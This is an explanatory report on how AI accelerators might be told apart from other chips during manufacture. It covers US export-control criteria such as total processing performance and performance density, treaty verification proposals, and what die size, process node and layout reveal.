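# How AI accelerators can be told apart from other chips during manufacture

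## How an AI accelerator is made and why anyone would want to recognise one in the factory

An AI accelerator is a processor built mainly to do the matrix arithmetic behind artificial intelligence in data centres, where thousands of them work together. The best-known examples are NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's Tensor Processing Units. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that GPUs began as chips for rendering graphics and still carry functions unrelated to AI, whereas Google's chips are specialised for AI. Accelerators are made in the same factories as the processors in phones, games consoles, servers and network equipment. Governments that restrict trade in accelerators, and researchers who draft treaties on AI, would like to tell them apart from other chips before they leave the factory.

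### What the chip does

A chip runs a neural network as a long series of multiplications. Each layer of the network has a large table of numbers, called a matrix of "weights". The chip multiplies the incoming data by this matrix and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, and inference runs the finished network. An accelerator does the multiplications in matrix engines, which are circuit blocks that multiply small matrices directly in hardware. An ordinary processor core would do the same arithmetic a few operations at a time.

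Fast arithmetic is only useful if memory supplies the numbers quickly enough, and often it doesn't. NVIDIA's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses this figure as its unit of computing capacity. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes. If the chip multiplies a single input by a matrix of weights, it fetches each weight once and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte. To keep its matrix engines busy, the chip would need 990 trillion bytes per second, but its memory delivers only a little over 3 trillion, so the engines would be idle more than 99% of the time.

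The usual remedy is to process many inputs together, so that each weight fetched from memory is used many times. A batch of 300 inputs raises the ratio to roughly 300 operations per byte, which is about enough to keep the engines fully occupied (ignoring the traffic for inputs and results). But large batches are not always available, for instance when a chatbot must answer a few users quickly, so designers also put the fastest memory they can get right beside the processor. This is currently high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies with a very wide connection to the processor.

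### From design file to module

Few companies make a chip from start to finish. MacroPolo's *Inside an AI Chip* describes the common arrangement, in which a "fabless" firm designs the chip, a foundry fabricates it, and contractors known as OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) assemble and package it. Intel and Samsung can do all three. NVIDIA is fabless, and its main foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. This division matters for recognising accelerators because each company sees a different part of the chip.

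Designing a leading accelerator takes a year or longer, according to IAPS, and produces a set of files that describe the physical layout of every layer. The designer knows what the chip is for, but the files that go to the foundry describe only its geometry, though that is more than any other outsider gets. An engineer could still infer a good deal from features such as the chip's area, its repeated blocks and the places where memory will connect, even if the designer never states a purpose.

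The foundry or a specialist supplier uses the files to make photomasks, the stencils through which a lithography machine projects each layer. Each mask shows one layer, and its pattern differs slightly from what will appear on the silicon because mask makers distort it to compensate for the way light spreads.

The foundry then prints the design onto a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. Each copy of the design on the wafer is called a die. Fabrication takes hundreds of steps, almost all of them automated, and inspection tools check for defects along the way. Foundry staff know which manufacturing process they are running, and they can measure the dies and count how many fit on the wafer. A production wafer normally carries only one design, so an observer who identifies one die has identified the others too.

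Manufacturers then test the dies. IAPS places this step after the wafer has been cut up, but manufacturers commonly also test dies on the wafer, touching their contacts with fine probes, to avoid paying to package dies that don't work. The test engineer learns which dies work and, from the test program, something about the blocks inside them. The foundry may cut the wafer into separate dies itself, a step called dicing, or ship it to an OSAT to be cut. The OSAT's staff can measure the bare dies but may not have the layout files.

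Many chips are packaged with just a protective cover and some connectors, but an accelerator such as the H100 needs more. TSMC uses a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) to place the GPU die beside six HBM stacks on an interposer, a layer with fine wiring that joins them. Other companies make the stacks, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, name SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the only three producers. Before packaging, the processor and memory are separate, often in different countries. Nobody looking at the logic wafer can see any HBM, although the die may carry the circuits meant to connect to it. Even after packaging, the stack count needs careful interpretation, because most versions of the H100 ship with only five of the six stacks enabled.

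In final test the chip runs at extreme temperatures and voltages, and the tester can measure how much power it draws and how many of its units function. An electronics manufacturer then mounts it on a circuit board with its power supply components to make a module, and fits the modules into servers. By this stage the chip usually has a product name, a distinctive connector and a large heatsink, but manufacture is nearly complete and the name is only the seller's claim about what the chip is.

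### Who needs to know

The United States already controls exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that these controls restrict benign uses as well as the military ones they target. Controls that also covered phone or network chips would restrict far more benign uses, so the American rules need to define which chips they cover. They do so mainly by total processing performance (peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers the chip works on).

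Proposed international agreements go further, since they would count accelerators everywhere and not only at one country's border. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals and found production tracking in six of them and inspections inside chip factories in three. The appeal of starting at the factory is that chips scatter afterwards. Of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, they report, the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owning company, and its catalogue of large data centres accounted for the location of only 15%. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification recommends tracking chips in preference to data centres for a related reason: many data centres do not train AI, and the chip supply chain has few entry points. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.)

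The number of relevant plants is small. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put it at fewer than 20 for new cutting-edge AI chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts fewer than two dozen facilities for all chips below 14 nanometres, as of 2023. An inspector would therefore know which buildings to visit, but accelerators share production lines with other products, so the inspector would still have to know which wafers to count.

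Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a chip's classification would determine how tightly it was controlled. Inspectors would follow every new AI chip from fabrication until it was installed in a declared facility. Any planned transfer would need 14 days' notice and approval from a new technical body, and plants where tracking proved infeasible would have to stop producing AI chips. Other advanced chips, meaning those made on a 28-nanometre process or better, could move freely between member states. A phone processor misclassified as an AI chip would face delays that its maker could hardly accept.

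### The claim that recognition is easy

The most confident claim that AI chips can be told apart from others comes from the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty's notes acknowledge that some of the same processes also produce smartphone chips, but state that "the chips themselves are easily differentiated". According to the notes, current AI chips would be identifiable by their large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiply components, among other factors, so monitoring would have little effect on the rest of the industry. The notes add that chip design will change and that this description covers only current chips.

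Scher and colleagues at MIRI repeat this passage almost word for word. Yet elsewhere in the document they write that no "bright line" separates AI chips from non-AI chips, and they decline to rely on one. They also consider their task harder than missile control. Under the 1987 INF treaty, inspectors at a factory gate could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, any vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile, whereas a chip's function is much harder to discern from the outside.

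These statements contradict each other less than they seem to, because typical accelerators and typical phone chips may be easy to separate even if some chips fall in between. Scher and colleagues avoid having to draw a line between chip types by regulating clusters. Their draft requires monitoring of any networked or co-located set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, whatever the chips are called. This rule is sensible for a data centre but does not help in a factory, where a wafer is not yet part of any cluster. An inspector at the foundry needs a criterion for the single chip, and for this the draft refers to an annex that nobody has written.

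### What verification research has to say about it

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the most concrete account of how to police a chip factory. Instruments on the machines would record production levels, auditors would look for undeclared purchases of materials, and continuous monitoring at the gates would catch undeclared shipments. These measures would help establish how many wafers a plant made and that none went missing, but not which chips were on them. Baker says that precisely which chips to monitor is an open question.

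*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that factory inspections could determine the quantity and nature of the chips produced, and suggests examining a sample midway through production. Its example is checking that chips contain an agreed security feature, which assumes that inspectors already know which chips should have it.

Others settle the matter by definition. Scher and Thiergart borrow the criteria of the American export controls: total performance, performance density, or marketing for data-centre use. The first two are calculated and the third is a commercial decision, so none can be seen on a wafer. Koopmanschap and Barten restrict their analysis to AI accelerators and exclude consumer GPUs and ordinary processors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists "What constitutes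 an AI-relevant chip?" and possible exceptions for consumer GPUs among the questions an international body would have to settle, but offers no answer. There is good reason to want to find AI-specialised hardware. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rest much of their case on it because it is physical, and so easier to control than data or algorithms, and because it far outperforms other hardware at AI work.

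Perhaps the nearest thing to research on recognition is a problem that Baker, Kulp and colleagues list as unsolved: checking that a scan of a chip's layout matches the code that describes its design. A solution would expose a factory that declared one chip and made another. Somebody would still have to read the declared design and decide what kind of chip it was.

### False alarms and misses

In this report, a marker is a physical feature that someone can observe during manufacture and that makes it more likely that a chip is an accelerator. Large HBM capacity is one candidate. A marker gives a false alarm when a chip that has it is not an accelerator, and a miss when an accelerator lacks it. False alarms are easy to underestimate because their number depends on how many non-accelerator chips there are.

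Suppose a group of plants makes a million chips, 1% of them accelerators, and a marker flags 95% of the accelerators but also wrongly flags 2% of the other chips. These figures are invented, but they would describe a rather good test.

| | Made | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| Other chips | 990,000 | 19,800 | 970,200 |
| All chips | 1,000,000 | 29,300 | 970,700 |

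Of the 29,300 flagged chips, 9,500, or about 32%, are accelerators. Raising that share to 90% would require cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%. Alternatively, the inspector could use the marker at a packaging plant where accelerators made up a fifth of output. With the same error rates, 92% of the chips flagged there would be accelerators.

The 500 misses may be worse than this, though they look minor by comparison. If each missed chip were as powerful as an H100, together they would be enough for 29 separate clusters above the limit Scher and colleagues set for unmonitored computing.

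Real errors would also cluster by design, unlike those in the table. Every chip of a given design has the same features, so a marker will tend to be wrong about a whole product line or not at all. This makes false alarms easier to handle, because an inspector who has examined one flagged network chip and cleared the design need not repeat the examination 19,800 times, provided there is a way to confirm that later wafers carry the same design. Misses are a more serious problem, because sampling may not reveal them. Baker gives a formula for the number of randomly chosen items an inspector must examine to have a probability *p* of finding at least one violation, when *M* items out of *N* are in violation: ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*). With 10,000 hidden accelerators among a million chips, 230 chips suffice for a 90% chance. But this assumes that the inspector can recognise an accelerator,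 and even examining all million chips would not reveal a hidden design that lacks the marker.

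## How the law defines a covered chip

American export law has a criterion for individual chips, and several of the treaty proposals borrow from it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the US Commerce Department office that writes export controls, lists advanced computing chips under entry 3A090. The entry names graphics processors, tensor processors, vision processors, programmable logic and several other types, but whether a chip is covered depends mostly on its arithmetic speed, not its type. Since October 2023 the bureau has measured that speed as total processing performance (TPP). Companies had complained that the looser measure it used in 2022 could be calculated in several ways.

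### Total processing performance

The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and a matrix multiplication consists of a very large number of these. The industry counts each one as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. Datasheet speeds, given in TOPS or TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second), usually include this factor already, in which case doubling them would count it twice.

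The bit length used is that of the longest input to the multiplication. Chips often add up the products in a longer format, but that length doesn't count. Multiplying by the bit length puts chips that favour different number formats on one scale. A matrix engine that handles 16-bit numbers can typically handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast, so its TPP is the same in both formats. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts.

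Three further instructions limit how an exporter can calculate TPP. First, the speed is the theoretical maximum, which the bureau takes to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. Second, it is the speed for dense matrices. Some chips can skip zeros that occur in a regular pattern, and their makers advertise a "sparse" speed that may be twice the dense one, but this does not count. Third, the exporter must add up the TPP of all the processing units. A chip with a matrix engine rated at a TPP of 1,200 and graphics cores rated at 500 has a TPP of 1,700, although neither part would reach the lowest threshold in 3A090 by itself.

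TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak performance, so a chip that spends most of its time waiting for data from memory can have the same TPP as one that never waits.

### Performance density

A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get round. A buyer who could not have one large chip could order several small ones and connect them. To prevent this, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a second measure in 2023:

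Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable die area includes every logic die made on a process with non-planar transistors, in which current flows through fins or sheets of silicon instead of along the flat surface of the wafer. Practically all leading-edge logic uses these transistors. Dies made on older, planar processes do not count, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap planar dies to the package.

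The bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) excludes HBM from the area calculation because it is memory, but includes every level of a stack of logic dies. A processor with two 400 mm² logic dies, one on top of the other, therefore has 800 mm² of applicable area, though it covers only 400 mm² of the package.

Cutting a chip into pieces reduces the TPP of each piece but doesn't change the density. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 4,000, which is below the main threshold, on about 200 mm² of silicon. Its density would still be about 19, so the density rule would cover it. That rule exempts chips with a TPP below 1,600. An H100 would have to be cut into ten pieces to get below that limit, and connecting ten times as many chips is a considerable handicap.

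### The thresholds

The entry has two tiers. The bureau reserves 3A090.a for the most powerful chips, and 3A090.b covers weaker ones that a well-resourced buyer could still use to train large models. (A further paragraph, 3A090.c, covers HBM itself.)

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
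| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

These figures date from October 2023. The bureau has since amended the entry but kept the approach. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a law-firm briefing from November 2026, still describes 3A090.a in terms of TPP and performance density.

The reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, restricts an ordinary die to about 858 mm². A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 mm² of logic to bring its density below 1.6, so every single-die data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more is covered by one paragraph or another. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 is covered unless its density is below 3.2, which takes more than 500 mm² of logic at the bottom of that range and more than 750 mm² at the top. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 is not covered, whatever its size.

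The strongest single-die chip for data centres that 3A090 doesn't cover has a TPP just below 2,400 and a die of at least 750 mm². Such a chip would be odd to build, since a die that size on a modern process could reach several times that TPP. The rule also gets tighter as manufacturing improves. If a company moves an unchanged design to a denser process, the die shrinks and its performance density rises, so a chip that was previously outside 3A090 may fall under it.

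### Two worked examples

NVIDIA lists the version of the H100 made for large servers at about 989 trillion dense operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its die measures 814 mm².

- TPP: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- Performance density: 15,800 ÷ 814 ≈ 19

The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, and its performance density is more than three times the 5.92 that would have been enough at a much lower TPP. The chip is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but its TPP is the same because TPP multiplies speed by bit length. Using the sparse speed from the datasheet would give a TPP of nearly 32,000, which is wrong under the rule.

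The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates a quota of 790 million TPP with about 50,000 high-end AI GPUs, or roughly 15,800 TPP per GPU.

NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule. It reportedly performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and is generally understood to use the same die design as the H100 with much of the arithmetic hardware disabled.

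- TPP: 148 × 16 ≈ 2,370
- Performance density: 2,370 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20's TPP of 2,370 is about 1% below the point where 3A090.b.1 begins. It exceeds the 1,600 in 3A090.b.2, but that provision does not cover the chip because its density is 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2. With the same TPP on a die smaller than about 740 mm², the density would have been high enough for the H20 to be covered. The H20 is very close to the strongest exempt chip that the thresholds allow, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

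If the two products share a die design, their wafers look alike and would be hard to tell apart in a factory. Yet one has almost seven times the TPP of the other, and only one meets the 2023 definition.

### Chips that are not for data centres

Gaming GPUs do matrix arithmetic too, and the performance-density rule would have covered many of them. For example, a gaming chip with a TPP of 3,000 on a 400 mm² die (invented but realistic figures) has a performance density of 7.5, which would place it in 3A090.a along with the H100.

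The Bureau of Industry and Security avoided this with a note to the entry. The note exempts a chip if its TPP is below 4,800 and it is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". The gaming chip in the example is exempt, but a chip with the same specifications that its maker sells for servers is not.

A gaming chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more remains in 3A090.a, but the bureau created a licence exception for it called Notified Advanced Computing. To ship such a chip to China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, the exporter notifies the bureau and waits up to 25 days to learn whether it needs a full licence. The exception also covers data-centre chips in the weaker 3A090.b tier, but not those in 3A090.a.

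Exporters use documents to show that a chip is not meant for data centres. Under corrections that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) published in April 2024, a notification must state the chip's TPP and performance density and include a data sheet or other document showing the design goal and how the company markets the product. Relying on documents is reasonable for export control, where sellers have to describe their goods anyway and lying about them is an offence, but it doesn't help someone who has only the silicon to examine. NVIDIA has sold one die design in both a gaming card, the RTX 4090, and a server card, the L40S, and a company can decide which dies go into which product after the wafer is finished.

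The data-centre test reduces false alarms in the legal sense by exempting many consumer chips that the performance thresholds would otherwise catch. But it also makes a chip's legal status depend partly on the seller's intentions.

### Memory bandwidth

The H20 also exposed a weakness in TPP, which leaves out memory bandwidth. The H20's reported memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes per second (GB/s), compared with 3,350 for the H100. On work limited by memory bandwidth, such as answering a few chatbot users at a time, an H20 should match or even beat an H100. The H20 needs only about 37 operations for each byte it fetches to keep its matrix engines fully busy, compared with roughly 300 for the H100. In April 2025 NVIDIA disclosed that the US government now required a licence to export to China the H20 or any chip matching its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination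 of the two.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made memory bandwidth a published criterion in January 2026. The same chips still need a licence for China under this rule. The bureau previously presumed that it would refuse applications, but it now considers them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s, and if the exporter meets further conditions. The policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau.

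Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined rate at which data can move between the chip and all its DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. It includes HBM inside the package and memory chips outside it, such as the GDDR memory on graphics cards. The exporter may leave out memory that the chip reaches over a link to other devices only if that traffic already counts towards the chip's "interconnect bandwidth", which the application must also state. The definition does not cover static memory on the processor die, so a chip that held its weights there might have hardly any DRAM bandwidth even if it could read them quickly.

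The bureau names two chips that qualify, NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory, at about 4,800 GB/s. AMD's published speed for the MI325X is about 1,307 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 20,900, and its memory delivers about 6,000 GB/s. The TPP limit of 21,000 is less than half a percent above the MI325X's TPP, so the bureau seems to have set the limit to fit an existing chip. The H20 also sat just below a limit, the one from 2023, but in that case the chip was designed to fit the rule.

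A tariff that took effect in the same month goes further in this direction, with a definition that comes close to naming a specific product. Deringer's *Semiconductor Articles Declaration* (2026), a customs broker's form for importers, describes a 25% duty on certain chips and on computers and parts containing them. The tariff text, as reproduced by GOMSA (2026), includes chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 if their DRAM bandwidth is above 4,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both conditions, while the H100 has the same TPP but too little bandwidth.

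Applicants for a China licence must also report the amount of DRAM in the package and the chip's peak power consumption, and explain any change in specifications since launch. An independent laboratory must confirm the main performance figures before shipment, so the bureau evidently does not expect to determine them by looking at the chip.

### From chips to data centres

The bureau has also used TPP, which can be added up across chips, to limit quantities. The January 2026 rule caps the combined TPP of a product shipped to China at half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set a quota of 790 million TPP for most countries. It also created an exception, License Exception Low Processing Performance (2025), for shipments of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to one recipient, or about 1,700 H100s.

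The Commerce Department never enforced the Diffusion Rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. According to the National Law Review (2026), the replacement regulates access to computing power as well as shipments of chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing access to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that share computing resources or workloads count as one. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed, can be exempt.

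Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The threshold depends on who uses the chips, which may change after installation. A data centre that takes on a Chinese customer can need authorisation for chips it has owned for years. Inspecting a chip, in the factory or elsewhere, therefore cannot show whether this rule covers it.

### Definitions in treaty proposals

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts computing capacity in H100s. Each H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the treaty's limit can be compared with the American ones.

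| Threshold | TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest TPP in 3A090 | 1,600 | 0.10 |
| 3A090.b.1, lower end | 2,400 | 0.15 |
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 | 0.30 |
| Case-by-case review for China, upper limit | 21,000 | 1.3 |
| Draft treaty, unmonitored cluster | 253,000 | 16 |
| Computing access under the November 2026 rule | 12,000,000 | 760 |

The treaty limit is less than a fortieth of the American threshold for data centres, as one would expect from a proposal meant to stop the development of superintelligence and not just to slow a rival. Unlike 3A090, the treaty covers weak chips if there are enough of them. A single H20 fell outside 3A090 as written in 2023, but about 107 H20s on one network would reach the treaty limit.

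An H100 is a more intuitive unit than TPP, but using it requires a rule for converting other chips. A rule that counted only 16-bit speed would give no score to an inference chip that works only with 8-bit numbers. The American formula avoids this problem by multiplying speed by bit length. Neither unit accounts for memory bandwidth, so an H20 counts as 15% of an H100 on both scales, even for work that it does about as well.

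Other proposals differ mainly in how much they leave to the seller. Scher and Thiergart adopt the data-centre test along with the other American criteria, and Koopmanschap and Barten's exclusion of consumer GPUs has much the same effect. The notes to the treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unusual in relying on physical features, but they give no quantities. The most practical criterion for a foundry is the 28-nanometre line, which was drawn for a different purpose. A foundry could apply it without measuring anything, but it also covers phone processors and many other chips that Scher and colleagues, who proposed the line, want to leave alone.

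### What a factory can measure

Almost all the legal definitions combine facts about silicon with facts about a product. The table separates them.

| Quantity | What a factory can establish | What depends on the finished product or its use |
|---|---|---|
| Die area | All of it, from the wafer or the bare die | Nothing |
| Planar or non-planar transistors | The foundry knows this from the process | Nothing |
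| Applicable die area | The packaging plant can add up the logic dies if it knows the process used for each | Nothing |
| Operations per second | The design files show how many arithmetic units there are | How many units work, the clock speed and the maker's claims |
| Bit length | The design files show which formats the circuits can handle | Which formats the maker enables |
| TPP | An estimate at best | The legal value |
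| Performance density | The area | The TPP |
| Designed or marketed for data centres | At most, hints from the design | Data sheets and sales material |
| Total DRAM bandwidth | The number of HBM stacks, at the packaging plant | Which stacks are active, their speed and any memory on the circuit board |
| DRAM capacity in the package | The number and type of HBM stacks | Which stacks are active |
| Peak power | Measurements in final test | The limit the maker sets |
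| TPP of a data centre | Nothing | The number of chips and who uses them |

Die area and transistor type are the only inputs to the legal definition that a foundry can fully determine, and both go into the denominator of performance density, which is TPP divided by applicable die area. Low density cannot exclude a data-centre chip on a single die smaller than 500 mm² from 3A090, so its status depends only on whether its TPP reaches 1,600. Whether low density could exclude a larger die is uncertain without knowing how many of its arithmetic units the maker will switch on.

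The American rules deal with this uncertainty by shifting the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export certain advanced logic chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that they belong in 3A090.a unless the company can rebut the presumption in one of the permitted ways. The bureau (2026) summarises these ways in a rule of April 2026, and some of them depend on who designed the chip or who packages it.

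## What the wafer shows: process node, die size and layout

A foundry can measure a die's size weeks before anyone can test its speed. Size is very useful for identifying NVIDIA's accelerators, because their dies are about as large as a lithography machine can print, but it helps very little with AMD's, which combine several dies no bigger than a phone processor.

### The reticle limit

A lithography machine prints the same rectangle repeatedly across a wafer, moving the wafer between exposures. Lenses or mirrors shrink the pattern on a mask (also called a reticle) to a quarter of its width and height and project it onto the silicon. Semiconductor Engineering's *Are Larger Reticle Sizes On The Horizon?* traces the limit on die size to the mask, which is six inches square throughout the industry. The usable part of the mask measures 104 by 132 mm, so the exposure field on the wafer is 26 by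 33 mm, or 858 mm². A larger die would need two exposures that join up exactly.

*ASML to work with major chipmakers to use latest tools for larger chips*, a September 2026 news report by Nellis, puts the practical maximum die size at about 800 mm² and names NVIDIA and Google among the companies that design chips up to that size. They use large dies because matrix arithmetic divides easily among many identical units, so a designer can nearly always use the room for another matrix engine. Two engines on one die also exchange data faster and with less energy than two on separate dies. Phone processors are much smaller because their designers have to consider battery life and retail price.

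NVIDIA reached the limit on die size years ago. *NVIDIA Hopper GPU Architecture and H100 Accelerator Announced* lists the die areas of three successive data-centre GPUs, ending with the H100, as 815, 826 and 814 mm². The transistor count rose from 21 billion to 80 billion over the same generations. A threshold based on performance would have needed revision in that time, but one based on die size would not.

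### Die areas of newer accelerators

NVIDIA has since moved to two large dies per package. *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis*, by the chip teardown company TechInsights, found two dies of nearly the maximum size in the B200. NVIDIA describes the B200's successor, Rubin, as a pair of "reticle limited" dies, and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts them at around 800 mm² each.

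AMD's MI355X has eight compute dies, each 110 mm² according to *AMD's MI355X does more with less silicon and it's catching Nvidia* (2026). The source is a minor website, but an error of a few square millimetres would not matter here.

Google, Amazon and Huawei disclose less. Google has said only that its TPU v4 die is smaller than 600 mm², and Huawei gave 456 mm² for the main die of its original Ascend 910 in 2019. Both chips are several generations old. Amazon does not appear to have published a die area for its Trainium chips. If Google now designs up to the limit, as Nellis reports, its dies have grown since the TPU v4.

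### Dies per wafer

An observer can estimate how many dies of a given size fit on a wafer:

Gross dies ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here *d* is the diameter of the wafer and *S* the area of the die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's. The second term, the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, subtracts the dies that the round edge cuts through. For an 814 mm² die on a 300 mm wafer, the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63. For a 100 mm² phone processor, it gives 706.9 − 66.6, or about 640. Real counts are slightly lower because the formula ignores the lanes where the saw will cut and an unused rim.

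| Chip | Area of each compute die (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Compute dies per package | Packages per wafer, if every die works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 814 | 63 | 1 | 63 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | About 800 | 64 | 2 | 32 |
| Google TPU v4 | Under 600 | Over 90 | 1 | Over 90 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 (2019) | 456 | 123 | 1 | 123 |
| AMD MI355X | About 110 | 579 | 8 | 72 |
| Phone processor (typical) | 100 | 640 | 1 | 640 |

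Anyone can tell a wafer with 63 dies from one with 640 by eye. But a wafer of MI355X compute dies looks much like a wafer of phone processors, even though it holds enough dies for slightly more accelerators than a wafer of H100s.

The observer also has to count dies, not exposures. SemiWiki notes that chipmakers commonly fit several small dies into one exposure field. A field of 26 by 33 mm holds six phone dies of 10 by 10 mm, so a wafer of phone chips may not need many more exposures than a wafer of accelerators. The sawing lanes, or the mask itself, show that each field contains six dies.

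If all 63 dies on a single H100 wafer worked, they would be enough for almost four clusters at the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s each.

### The process node

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as "3 nm". In *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, Grunewald and Phenicie (2023) warn that these names no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip. The names still indicate roughly how densely a foundry can pack transistors.

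The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) calls the node "immediately verifiable by the foundry", and for that reason prefers it to a customer's statements about performance. (The same rule also relies on transistor counts.)

A recent node is weak evidence that a chip is an accelerator, because phone processors are made on the same nodes. AMD lists 2 nm and 3 nm processes for the MI455X, its July 2026 accelerator, and phone makers also buy chips made on both. The overlap exists in China too. Grunewald and Phenicie describe a 2023 Huawei phone chip made on a 7 nm process, the most advanced that any Chinese foundry had achieved by then. An old node is much better evidence that a chip is not a leading accelerator, because the chip would have too few transistors to compete.

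Sometimes the process identifies the customer. According to NVIDIA (2022), TSMC makes the H100 on 4N, a process customised for NVIDIA. A foundry worker who sees a wafer on that line knows it is NVIDIA's, but can't tell from the process alone whether it holds AI accelerators, because NVIDIA has also used 4N for gaming chips.

### What the layout shows

The H100's die consists largely of copies of one block. NVIDIA describes the full design as having 144 compute units in eight clusters, with four matrix engines in each unit. The version for large servers has only 132 units switched on, which allows NVIDIA to sell dies with a few faulty units. AMD does something similar with the MI455X, whose compute dies each contain two groups of 16 units plus spares, according to XPU.pub.

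On-chip memory also forms regular blocks. The full H100 design has 60 MB of shared cache. Most of the MI455X's cache is on separate dies, and Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* counts 96 blocks of 1 MB on each.

The circuits that connect a die to external memory usually run along its edges, where the wires out of the die are shortest. The full H100 design has 12 memory controllers, each 512 bits wide, or 6,144 bits in total. NVIDIA's largest gaming die, the GB202, has 512 bits in total. AleksandarK's *NVIDIA GB202 "Blackwell" Die Exposed, Shows the Massive 24,576 CUDA Core Configuration* places the GB202's memory interfaces along three edges of the die.

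The width of the memory interface is a more useful clue than the repeated blocks. A photograph in Tom's Hardware's *GB202 die shot beautifully showcases Blackwell in all its glory* shows that the GB202 graphics chip has a cache in the middle and 12 clusters of compute units around it, an arrangement that could easily be mistaken for an accelerator's. At about 750 mm², the GB202 is also nearly as large as an accelerator. Only two of the 66 pairs of compute units in the H100 accelerator can run graphics, but an observer would need to know the design well to notice.

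Die photographs show more than an inspector would see in a factory, because photographers usually strip off the wiring or take an infrared image through the back of the silicon. On a finished wafer, many layers of metal wiring cover the transistors (17 layers on the MI355X's compute die), and contacts cover much of the wiring. The compute units are easier to see before the wiring goes on. But wafers travel between machines in sealed containers, so an inspector would have to ask the foundry to take one out.

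| Feature | Finished wafer | Unfinished wafer under a microscope | Design file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and number of dies | Visible | Visible | Exact dimensions |
| Process node | Not visible to the eye | Fine structures give clues | Identifiable from the design rules |
| Repeated compute units | Faint at best | A repeating pattern | Number and position |
| Memory blocks | Faint at best | Dense, regular areas | Capacity and position |
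| Edge interfaces | Suggested by the contacts | Visible as distinct strips | Type and width |
| Function of the compute units | Not visible | Not visible | Can be worked out with effort |

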